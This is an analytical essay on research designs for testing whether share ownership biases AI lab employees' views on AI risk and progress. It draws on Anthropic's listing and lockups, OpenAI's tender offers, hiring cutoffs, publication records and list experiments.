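Anthropic's listing raised the value of employees' shares and let them sell some on the same day. From the first day of trading, directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the limit as 10 per cent of the group's locked-up securities. At the offer price, an employee with 100,000 shares had $8.3 million at stake. If she sold her full 10 per cent at the opening price, her remaining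 90,000 shares were worth $10 million, so she had more at stake than the night before even after selling as much as she could. MarketWatch points out that nobody outside the company knows how many employees sold.

The next releases come on 15 December (up to 303 million shares), 5 January (another 303 million), 19 January (353 million) and 2 February (353 million). These may be poor dates for surveying employees, because the releases may free very few employees' shares. EconoTimes describes them as dates for "other restricted shares", separate from the staff's first-day allowance. The releases include non-voting Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as belonging mainly to strategic business partners. Fore reports that employees can sell another 35 per cent of their stock only after the company announces its 2026 results.

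If so, these four dates can't show what happens when employees reduce their exposure. They could still be useful for studying the price. If a business partner sells millions of shares on 15 December and the price drops, employees become poorer for a reason unrelated to AI. But investors also know the dates, and if they expect heavy selling, the price will probably fall beforehand.

The idea that equity changes beliefs has several versions, which make different predictions about these events. Mayraz's formula implies that bias depends on the number of dollars at stake. It might instead depend on the proportion of a person's wealth at stake, since someone who has $60 million may not care much about the last $10 million. Jha and Shayo's result suggests that owning shares leads people to pay attention to new subjects, and that the effect lasts after they sell. Alternatively, a rising share price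 might simply put everyone at the company in a good mood.

| Version | Share price doubles | Employees may sell but don't | Employees sell half their shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias depends on dollars at stake | Bias increases | No change | Bias decreases |
| Bias depends on proportion of wealth at stake | Hardly any change | No change | Bias decreases |
| Owning shares directs attention | Little change | No change | Little change |
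| A rising price improves the mood | Everyone more optimistic, whatever they own | No change | No change |

The engineer from the earlier example, with $4.2 million at stake and $300,000 in other savings, shows how different the first two versions are. If the share price doubles, so do the dollars she has at stake, but the proportion of her wealth in the company rises only from 93 to 97 per cent. If she sells half her stake instead, the proportion falls to 47 per cent. A researcher who looked only at share prices could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that equity doesn't matter. Sales are a better test because both versions predict that they will have a large effect.

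### Why the listing is a messy experiment

Employees choose whether to sell their shares, so those who sell and those who keep them probably already differ in optimism. According to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, staff at the AI chip maker Cerebras who kept their shares after its listing had lost money six months later. These were presumably the more confident employees.

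The standard solution is to compare people who were allowed to sell with people who weren't, whether or not they sold. Suppose that permission to sell raises a group's average estimate of the risk by 1 point, and that a third of those with permission sold. If permission had no effect on those who kept their shares, the sellers' estimates must have risen by about 3 points on average. At Anthropic, though, all the non-founder staff got the same allowance on the same day. The founders are the obvious comparison group, but there are only seven of them. Recent recruits with only unvested units could not sell either, but they differ from veterans in many other ways.

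The first allowance was also too small to tell us much. If selling everything would change an employee's estimate by 5 points, selling 10 per cent might change it by half a point. A researcher would need more than 6,000 people per group to detect that, even if she asked each of them twice, and Anthropic doesn't have that many employees. Selling 35 per cent might change the estimate by 1.75 points. Detecting that would take about 510 people per group, which is difficult but not unrealistic.

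The larger allowance poses a different problem because it begins on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results. If the results are excellent, employees will learn that AI is selling better than they expected, the share price will jump, and two days later many of them will sell. Surveys in January and March would measure only the combined effect of these events. A short third survey between the announcement and the first sales would separate the effect of the news from the effect of selling, although the researcher would have only a day or two to carry it out.

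Employees also know the rules in advance, because Anthropic published the terms of the early releases more than a week before trading began. An employee could therefore have decided to sell before the release date, and perhaps begun to think about the company as a seller would, which makes a sudden change in opinion on that date less likely. But nobody can move the date to suit their opinions, and researchers have time to prepare. They can still ask employees what they think before the larger allowance, as long as they do so before the results come out.

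The hardest problem is that good news about AI raises the share price and also gives people good reasons to change their minds. If a lab's new model can complete a month of an engineer's work unsupervised, the shares will rise, and even a sensible person with no shares will expect faster progress. The resulting correlation between the share price and employees' beliefs would look like bias.

One way round this is to look for price changes that have little to do with AI. After the listing, Anthropic's shares fell more than 10 per cent in early trading on 20 November, as part of a wider sell-off in AI companies (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). This is a weak test, because whatever worried investors about AI in general could reasonably have affected employees too. Three days later the shares fell again while companies that build AI infrastructure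 surged. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that the causes were Anthropic's governance and the number of shares waiting for release. That fall is a much better test, because the supply of Anthropic shares has no bearing on how fast AI will advance. The 15.9 per cent rise on 30 November is a poor test, since it came during a public debate about slowing some AI development.

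Employees' views on safety may be easier to study than their views on how fast AI will progress. A surprisingly capable model is a good reason to expect faster progress, and owning shares gives people a motive to believe the same thing, so the two explanations predict the same change. But such a model is, if anything, a reason to worry more about losing control of AI. If employees with large holdings became less worried on the day the model pushed up the share price, and colleagues with small holdings didn't, the drop in worry would be hard to explain as a sensible response to the news.

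More respondents would not solve these problems. The formula accounts for chance differences between people, but there was only one listing, and all the respondents were exposed to the same other events that week. A better study would ask a few hundred employees the same two questions every month for several years and compare their answers with dozens of rises and falls in the share price, much as Cowgill and Zitzewitz did with Google's internal bets.

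### Recruits on either side of a price rise

The best comparison might be between people who joined the same lab a few weeks apart. Suppose a private lab gives every new engineer $2 million worth of shares. In January the price is $20 a share, so each recruit gets 100,000 shares. On 1 February a funding round raises the price to $40, and recruits after that date get 50,000. When the lab goes public at $83 a share, the January recruits have $8.3 million each and the February recruits have $4.15 million.

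The two groups answered the same interview questions, have worked at the lab for almost the same time and have heard the same news. Most of them didn't choose whether they were hired before or after the funding round. If bias depends on how much money is at stake, the January recruits should be less worried about AI, and each later change in the share price should affect their views about twice as much. If selection explains everything, the groups should give similar answers.

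Such a study should count the shares that the lab originally granted, not those that each person still holds, because optimists sell fewer.

Some recruits may have known that a funding round was coming and hurried to sign in January, and they would tend to be people who cared about the money. News of the higher valuation might also have attracted more optimistic candidates in February. The researcher could compare only people who started interviewing before any rumours of the round, and check whether the two groups wrote different things about AI before they applied. She would also need to know whether the lab kept the dollar value of its grants the same. A policy like Anthropic's of not negotiating offers would also help.

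The main limitation is sample size. If the lab hires 150 people a month and half of them answer the survey, each group has 75 people. The researcher would need to combine nine or ten funding rounds to compare the groups once, but only three to compare how their answers changed around a large movement in the price. Anthropic's valuation more than quadrupled in nine months of 2026, so large movements have not been rare.

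### Vesting cliffs and tender offers

Vesting cliffs are less useful, because an employee who expects to stay has most of her exposure before any shares vest. OpenAI's decision to drop its cliff barely changed how much recruits had at stake, although it gave some of them shares earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their views. Suppose a recruit with 48,000 shares has worked for three months and has a 90 per cent chance of staying for the rest of the schedule. Under a six-month cliff, she has the equivalent of 43,200 shares at stake. Without the cliff, she owns 3,000 and has a 90 per cent chance of receiving the other 45,000, which makes 43,500, less than 1 per cent more.

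The change could help show whether new staff speak freely. At $50 a share, a recruit whom OpenAI dismisses after five months now leaves with $250,000 instead of nothing. If fear of leaving with nothing had kept recruits quiet, they should now raise objections earlier in their first year, though some people, like Coxon, speak up whatever they stand to lose.

Researchers could use the two-year minimum for selling in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer as a natural experiment. Someone who joined in September 2023 could sell up to $30 million of shares, while someone who joined that December could not sell any. They had worked there for almost the same time, and the rule, rather than their own optimism, determined which of them could sell.

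Few people joined close to the cutoff. OpenAI had about 700 employees in November 2023. If it had been doubling every year, it was hiring about 30 people a month, so roughly 90 people would have joined in the three months on each side of the cutoff. Even if all of them had stayed and answered two surveys, a researcher would be likely to detect only an effect of about 4 points or more. The date also complicates the comparison, because the September recruits went through Altman's dismissal as employees, while the December recruits watched it from outside and still decided to join. If the two groups disagree about whether to trust the company, the tender offer may not be the reason.

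### Google's staff as a comparison group

Researchers at Google DeepMind are an obvious comparison group for Anthropic's listing, because they do similar work and follow the same AI news but hold shares in Alphabet. The listing still affects them somewhat. Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, and Alphabet's shares rose 4.1 per cent before trading opened on the day of the listing, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Alphabet also bought more Anthropic shares at the offer price in a private sale.

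That morning, $3 million of Alphabet shares gained about $123,000, while $3 million of Anthropic shares, valued at the offer price, gained about $1 million. If bias depends on how many dollars employees have at stake, comparing the two workforces would understate the effect of equity by roughly an eighth.

A more serious objection is that the listing meant something different to each workforce. It was a success for Anthropic's staff, but Google DeepMind's staff also saw a competitor raise more than $100 billion, which might make them expect a faster and more dangerous race. If their estimates of the risk rose for that reason while those of Anthropic's staff stayed the same, equity would appear to have made Anthropic's staff complacent. It is safer to compare employees of one company who have different holdings, even if those holdings don't divide them as clearly.

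### When OpenAI let former staff speak

In May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former employees from promises not to criticise it. Until then, people who left had risked losing vested equity if they refused to sign one. The release changed what former employees could safely say, but not what they had seen at the company or how many shares they owned. It is therefore a natural experiment on the gap between what they believed and what they said, but it can't show whether their shares had affected what they believed.

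In a hypothetical case, 4 per cent of OpenAI's former staff publicly criticised its safety practices in the year before the release, and 15 per cent in the year after. Over the same period, the figure for former staff of other labs rose from 5 to 8 per cent. OpenAI's increase would be 8 percentage points larger, which would suggest that about one in twelve of its former employees had been keeping quiet because of the agreement.

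One difficulty is that the agreements themselves caused a scandal. Someone who had left on good terms might have become a critic after learning how the company treated her colleagues, in which case she had not been hiding anything. A researcher could exclude complaints about the agreements and count only statements about events the person witnessed at OpenAI. Private messages or notes from before May 2024 would be better evidence, if former employees were willing to share them, because they would show whether people were already saying privately what they later said in public.

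The release may also have come too late to reveal everything that former staff had held back. Many still owned shares that they could not easily sell, and some wanted jobs at other labs. A former employee who thought the company was reckless might have stayed silent until she sold her shares.

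## Following people before they join a lab and after they leave

To measure entry selection, a researcher needs to know what people thought before they joined a lab. Their views after they leave can help separate the influence of shares from that of colleagues. Four kinds of study could use this information.

| Study | Comparison | Key assumption | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | People narrowly hired and narrowly rejected, before any offer and again later | Near the cutoff, luck decides who gets the job | Rejected candidates ignore the later survey |
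| Offers | People who accept an offer and people who decline it | Without the job, both groups' views would have changed equally | People who decline join a rival lab |
| Texts | What researchers write before and after joining, and what similar people at universities write over the same period | Researchers publish as freely as before | The company holds back critical papers |
| Leavers | People who keep their shares and people who sell or forfeit them | With the same shares, both groups' views would have changed equally | People's views affect what they do with their shares |

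### Applicants who just miss out

The best model for the applicant study is research on Teach For America, a programme that sends American graduates to teach in poor communities for two years. The programme scores its applicants, and those just above the cutoff are much like those just below it. If the two groups hold different beliefs years later, the programme is the likely cause. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, found that taking part made people more racially tolerant and more optimistic about poor children's prospects. Mo and Conn (2017), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, applied the same method to a survey of more than 32,000 applicants and also found an effect on beliefs. In Vanderbilt University's *Teach for America service leads to empathy* (2017), Mo said the programme was not simply selecting people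 who already thought that way. The teachers received no equity, so a job can evidently change beliefs without it.

A researcher would ask a lab's candidates about AI risk before their first interview and again two years later. In the earlier worked example, outsiders put the risk at 20 per cent and recruits put it at 14 per cent before they joined. If all applicants averaged 16 per cent, then 4 points of the 6-point gap come from who applies. The other 2 come from whom the lab chooses and who accepts.

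To find the effect of the job, the researcher compares only candidates near the cutoff. Suppose the estimates on both sides averaged 15 per cent at first, and two years later averaged 12.2 per cent just above the cutoff and 14 per cent just below it, a difference of 1.8 points. Some people above the cutoff turned the job down, and some below it joined another frontier lab. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second ended up at a lab, the hiring decision changed whether 60 per cent of candidates worked at one. The job therefore lowered those people's estimates by an average of 1.8 ÷ 0.6, or 3 points. This method can't separate the effect of the shares from that of the rest of the job.

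Labs may not have a usable cutoff in their interview scores. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, had this problem with papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Referees rate papers from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning "marginally accept", but editors also use their own judgement, and the chance of acceptance rose smoothly with the average rating instead of jumping at 6. A lab would have the same problem if its hiring manager often overruled the interview scores.

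Getting replies may be harder still. Education Next's *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education* describes a survey of 91,752 people who had reached Teach for America's final selection stage. Of these, 27 per cent started the survey and 21 per cent finished it. Candidates rejected by a lab may be even less willing to help. If those who worry about AI risk reply more often than the rest, a researcher who had surveyed both groups before their interviews could at least see what views the dropouts had held.

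### People who turn the job down

A lab wants to hire both the people who accept its offers and those who decline, so its preferences cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Suppose the lab in the example makes 100 offers. The 80 people who accept average 14 per cent and the 20 who decline average 19 per cent, so the average across all 100 is 15 per cent. Of the remaining 2 points of entry selection, 1 comes from whom the lab chose and 1 from who accepted.

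The researcher asks both groups again after two years. If those who accepted have lowered their estimates by an average of 3 points and those who declined by 1, the job appears to account for 2 points. But 12 of the 20 who declined may have joined a rival lab that offered them more money. If those 12 also lowered their estimates by 3 points, the other eight must have raised theirs by an average of 2 to produce the overall drop of 1. Relative to those eight, who stayed out of frontier labs, the recruits' estimates fell by 5 points.

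Eight people are too few to rely on, and some may have declined the job because they were already becoming more worried. Their estimates would then have risen even if they had taken it. Surveying people several times before the offer would help show whether their worry was already rising.

Recruits who accept a job but cannot start it would be a better comparison group. The United States has long allocated some skilled-work visas by lottery, and recruits who lose the lottery wanted the job as much as those who win. Few people would be in this position, though, and a lab with a London office might employ them there with the same shares.

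### What researchers publish before and after a move

Thousands of AI researchers have left universities for companies, and many published papers before and after the move. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American job records and found that the share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the share of computer science PhD graduates working at one of six large technology firms three years after graduating rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 11 per cent in 2020.

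*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) finds that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the academics most likely to move to industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move in the following year as those with ten years' experience and average citations. A fair study would therefore compare young, highly cited researchers who join a lab with similar researchers who don't.

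Gender may also affect the comparison. Miserocchi and colleagues found that having a paper accepted at ICLR made male students more likely to join a top firm and female students more likely to get a permanent-track university job. In Pew Research Center's survey, male experts were much more positive about AI than female experts. If the same is true of these students, their career choices would make company researchers more optimistic on average, even if nobody changed their mind.

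This research measures careers, pay and publications, so it does not show whether people change their views when they move. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) compared the citations of researchers who moved with those of similar researchers who stayed. They suggested comparing the text of papers from before and after a move as a next step.

The closest existing comparison of what university and industry researchers write about harm is based on papers from the NeurIPS conference, which in 2020 required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. Authors effectively declined to write one in 11 per cent of university papers and 7 per cent of industry papers. The difference could be chance, because only 122 papers came purely from industry and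 eight of them lacked a real statement. Privacy, bias, robustness and safety were common subjects in both sectors. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

Company researchers were therefore no more reluctant than academics to write about harm, at least when a conference required it. But counting words is a crude measure of how worried someone is. These papers also can't be used to track how one person's writing changed after a move, because nearly a third had authors from both sectors and NeurIPS dropped the separate statement the following year.

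A study could start with a few hundred researchers who joined frontier labs and similar researchers who stayed at universities. It would collect their papers, posts and dated forecasts from the three years before and after each move. Readers who did not know the author's employer or the date would give each text one score for how fast it implied AI would advance and another for how dangerous it implied AI was. The study would then compare how the scores changed for researchers who moved and those who stayed.

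If the tone of a researcher's writing about AI risk changed a year before she joined a lab, the job cannot have caused the change directly. Her new opinions may have led her to the lab, or she may have been writing to appeal to a future employer. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who later joined top firms had been publishing more and more AI papers beforehand, possibly to attract recruiters.

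Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers write 65 per cent fewer papers a year after the move. Companies often review what their staff publish. Jurowetzki and colleagues mention Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models.

Company review could make it look as if people had changed their minds. Suppose a group of academics publishes 100 papers a year, 40 of which discuss a serious danger. After they join a lab they write 50, and 20 discuss a danger, the same proportion. If the lab releases the other 30 but only five of these 20, the public sees 35 papers, and the share that discuss a danger falls from 40 to 14 per cent.

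A researcher can partly deal with this by dating each paper from its first submission, since authors may have finished it before they changed jobs. She can also analyse personal posts and forecasts separately from papers. If only the papers become more positive, company review is a likely cause. If the posts change too, the authors may have changed their minds or become more careful about what they say. Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* could supplement these texts, since anyone can match the public names to job histories. However, they show people's views at only one time.

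### Leavers and their shares

A researcher studying people who leave a lab needs their answers from before they resigned, because people remember their old opinions poorly. She then groups them by what happened to their shares and where they went. Suppose that among those who join nonprofits, people who kept their shares raise their estimates of the risk by 2 points over the next year, and people who sold raise theirs by 5. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra 3 points would come from no longer owning the shares. The 2 points common to both groups could come from the new workplace or from whatever made them leave.

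Former employees who still hold shares probably differ from those who don't, because optimists tend to keep their shares. People who forfeit their shares, as Coxon did at Anthropic, often leave early, so they have also spent less time with their colleagues. The two-year minimum in OpenAI's October 2025 sale could allow a fairer comparison, because it also applied to former staff. Researchers could compare people who left after 23 months, and so couldn't sell, with people who left after 25 months and could, although few people will have left so close to the limit.

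If a new employer, such as a government institute, requires staff to sell their AI shares, their own optimism doesn't determine whether they sell. But everyone who joins changes workplace and loses the shares at about the same time, so a researcher can't tell which caused any change in their views. She would need to compare them with people who join a similar employer that lets them keep their shares.

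People who leave a lab are also influenced by where they go next. A government institute or a nonprofit that tests models for danger will tend to attract worried people and surround them with others like them. A nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI also gives its staff an incentive to believe the warnings. If people become more worried after moving to one of these places, that does not show that the lab had made them complacent.

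People who move to a rival lab usually get new shares in place of their old ones. Their financial interest in the industry may hardly change, even though their interest in each company changes a great deal. A researcher should ask them separately about the danger from AI in general and about each company's safeguards. If an engineer soon trusts her new employer more and her old one less, without changing her view of AI in general, the cause could be her new shares or her new colleagues. Comparing her with people who kept their old shares would help separate these two effects, because those people still have a financial reason to think well of both companies.

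### Asking without learning anyone's answer

All of these studies depend on what people are willing to write or tell a researcher. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he told the BBC that people still there were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Hubinger publicly agreed with his warning, but nobody knows how many others agreed and kept quiet.

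Asking people directly whether they keep quiet is not much help. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a marketing agency's survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity and 42 per cent fear that the industry would blacklist them. But "AI workers" covers far more people than frontier lab staff, and the concerns included ordinary ones about accuracy. People may also be wrong about their own reasons.

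A list experiment lets people reveal a view without anyone learning who holds it. Blair and Imai explain the method in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* with a 1991 American survey on racial prejudice. Interviewers read respondents a list of things that might anger them and asked how many did, but not which ones. Some respondents, chosen at random, heard the same list plus an item about a black family moving in next door. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people the extra item angered.

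At a lab, half of the staff might see three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", "I have worked at a university" and "I speak more than one language". The other half would see those three and "Our next model is too dangerous to release". Everyone reports only how many of the statements they consider true. If the first group averages 1.60 and the second 1.95, the difference of 0.35 means that about 35 per cent of the staff agree with the fourth statement. If only 22 per cent agree when asked directly, the reporting gap is 13 percentage points.

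This works only if people count honestly and the fourth statement doesn't change how they answer the other three. Anyone who answers "four" reveals her opinion, so the three harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person.

The protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9 and each group has 200 people, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a researcher would need about 750 people per group, or 28 per cent of Anthropic's staff, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 13-point gap, even if she knew the direct answer exactly.

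Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the gap between people's honest answers and the answers they give when asked directly is usually under 10 percentage points. To detect a 10-point gap with a list experiment, the researcher would need nearly half of Anthropic's workforce to take part. Lab employees may have more to hide than the typical survey respondent, because a careless answer could threaten shares worth millions. But if the gap is only a few points, an ordinary confidential question will give a better estimate.

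*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) shows how researchers can recover some of the precision by also asking the direct question. The 22 per cent who openly agree have already revealed their view, so the researcher needs the list only for the other 78 per cent. If the list shows that one in six of those secretly agrees, the total is 22 + 78 ÷ 6, or 35 per cent, as before. In this example the margin of error would shrink by about an eighth.

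The combined method assumes that nobody pretends to agree, which may be false at a lab where worrying about safety is respectable. Suppose 10 per cent of the staff, mostly on product teams, hide their worry, and another 10 per cent, mostly on safety teams, exaggerate theirs. The two errors cancel out, and the lab appears to have no reporting gap. Separate results for each team would show the misreporting, but would need many more people.

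### Studying labs that refuse to take part

Labs have understandable reasons to refuse researchers access. If a third of a lab's staff said its next model was too dangerous to release, journalists, regulators and anyone suing the company would want to see the survey. A listed company's lawyers might worry about whether it had to tell investors. Applicants' interview scores are also private. The labs that agree may be those that expect flattering results, so even good access to one or two could give a misleading picture of the industry.

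An outside body, such as a university or a government institute, could still do much of this work by recruiting people before they apply. It could pay several thousand PhD students to answer the same questions about AI every year and to report whether they had applied to a lab, how far they had got, and whether they had accepted any offer. It would email them at personal addresses so that it could still reach them after they changed jobs. Without the scores, it couldn't tell which applicants had only narrowly been rejected, but it could compare those hired with those rejected after the final interview.

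In 2020, 11 per cent of computer science graduates joined one of the six large technology firms. At that rate, a panel of 5,000 students would include about 550 who did so. If half of them kept answering, the remaining 275 would be enough to detect a 3-point change in their estimates, provided that people's answers are fairly stable from year to year. Most of those firms are not frontier labs, so the body would probably need a larger panel or need to recruit at the universities and fellowships from which the labs hire most.

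The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this could help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. But only 20 of the panel's 339 experts worked at the leading AI companies. If 3 per cent of the others joined one each year, the Institute would gain about ten people a year surveyed both before and after they moved.

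Conference decisions offer another way to study the effect of joining a company. Miserocchi and colleagues followed about 18,000 people submitting to ICLR for the first time. Having a paper accepted raised their chance of moving to a top firm by about 4 percentage points, compared with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Luck plays a large part in these decisions. When NeurIPS had a second group of reviewers assess the same papers in 2014, they rejected 60 per cent of those the first group had accepted. A researcher could therefore ask accepted and rejected authors about AI risk and treat the decision as something like a lottery for company jobs.

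But most accepted authors don't change jobs because of the decision. If acceptance moves 5 in every 100 into a company, and the job lowers their estimates by 3 points, the average for all 100 falls by only 0.15 points. Even if all 18,000 authors replied and were split evenly between the two groups, the study would be likely to detect an effect only if the job changed people's estimates by about 17 points or more. Acceptance might also make people more optimistic about AI wherever they worked.

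A panel of students is the more promising option, but it has to start surveying them before they apply for jobs. It is too late to do that for the thousands of people already at the labs.
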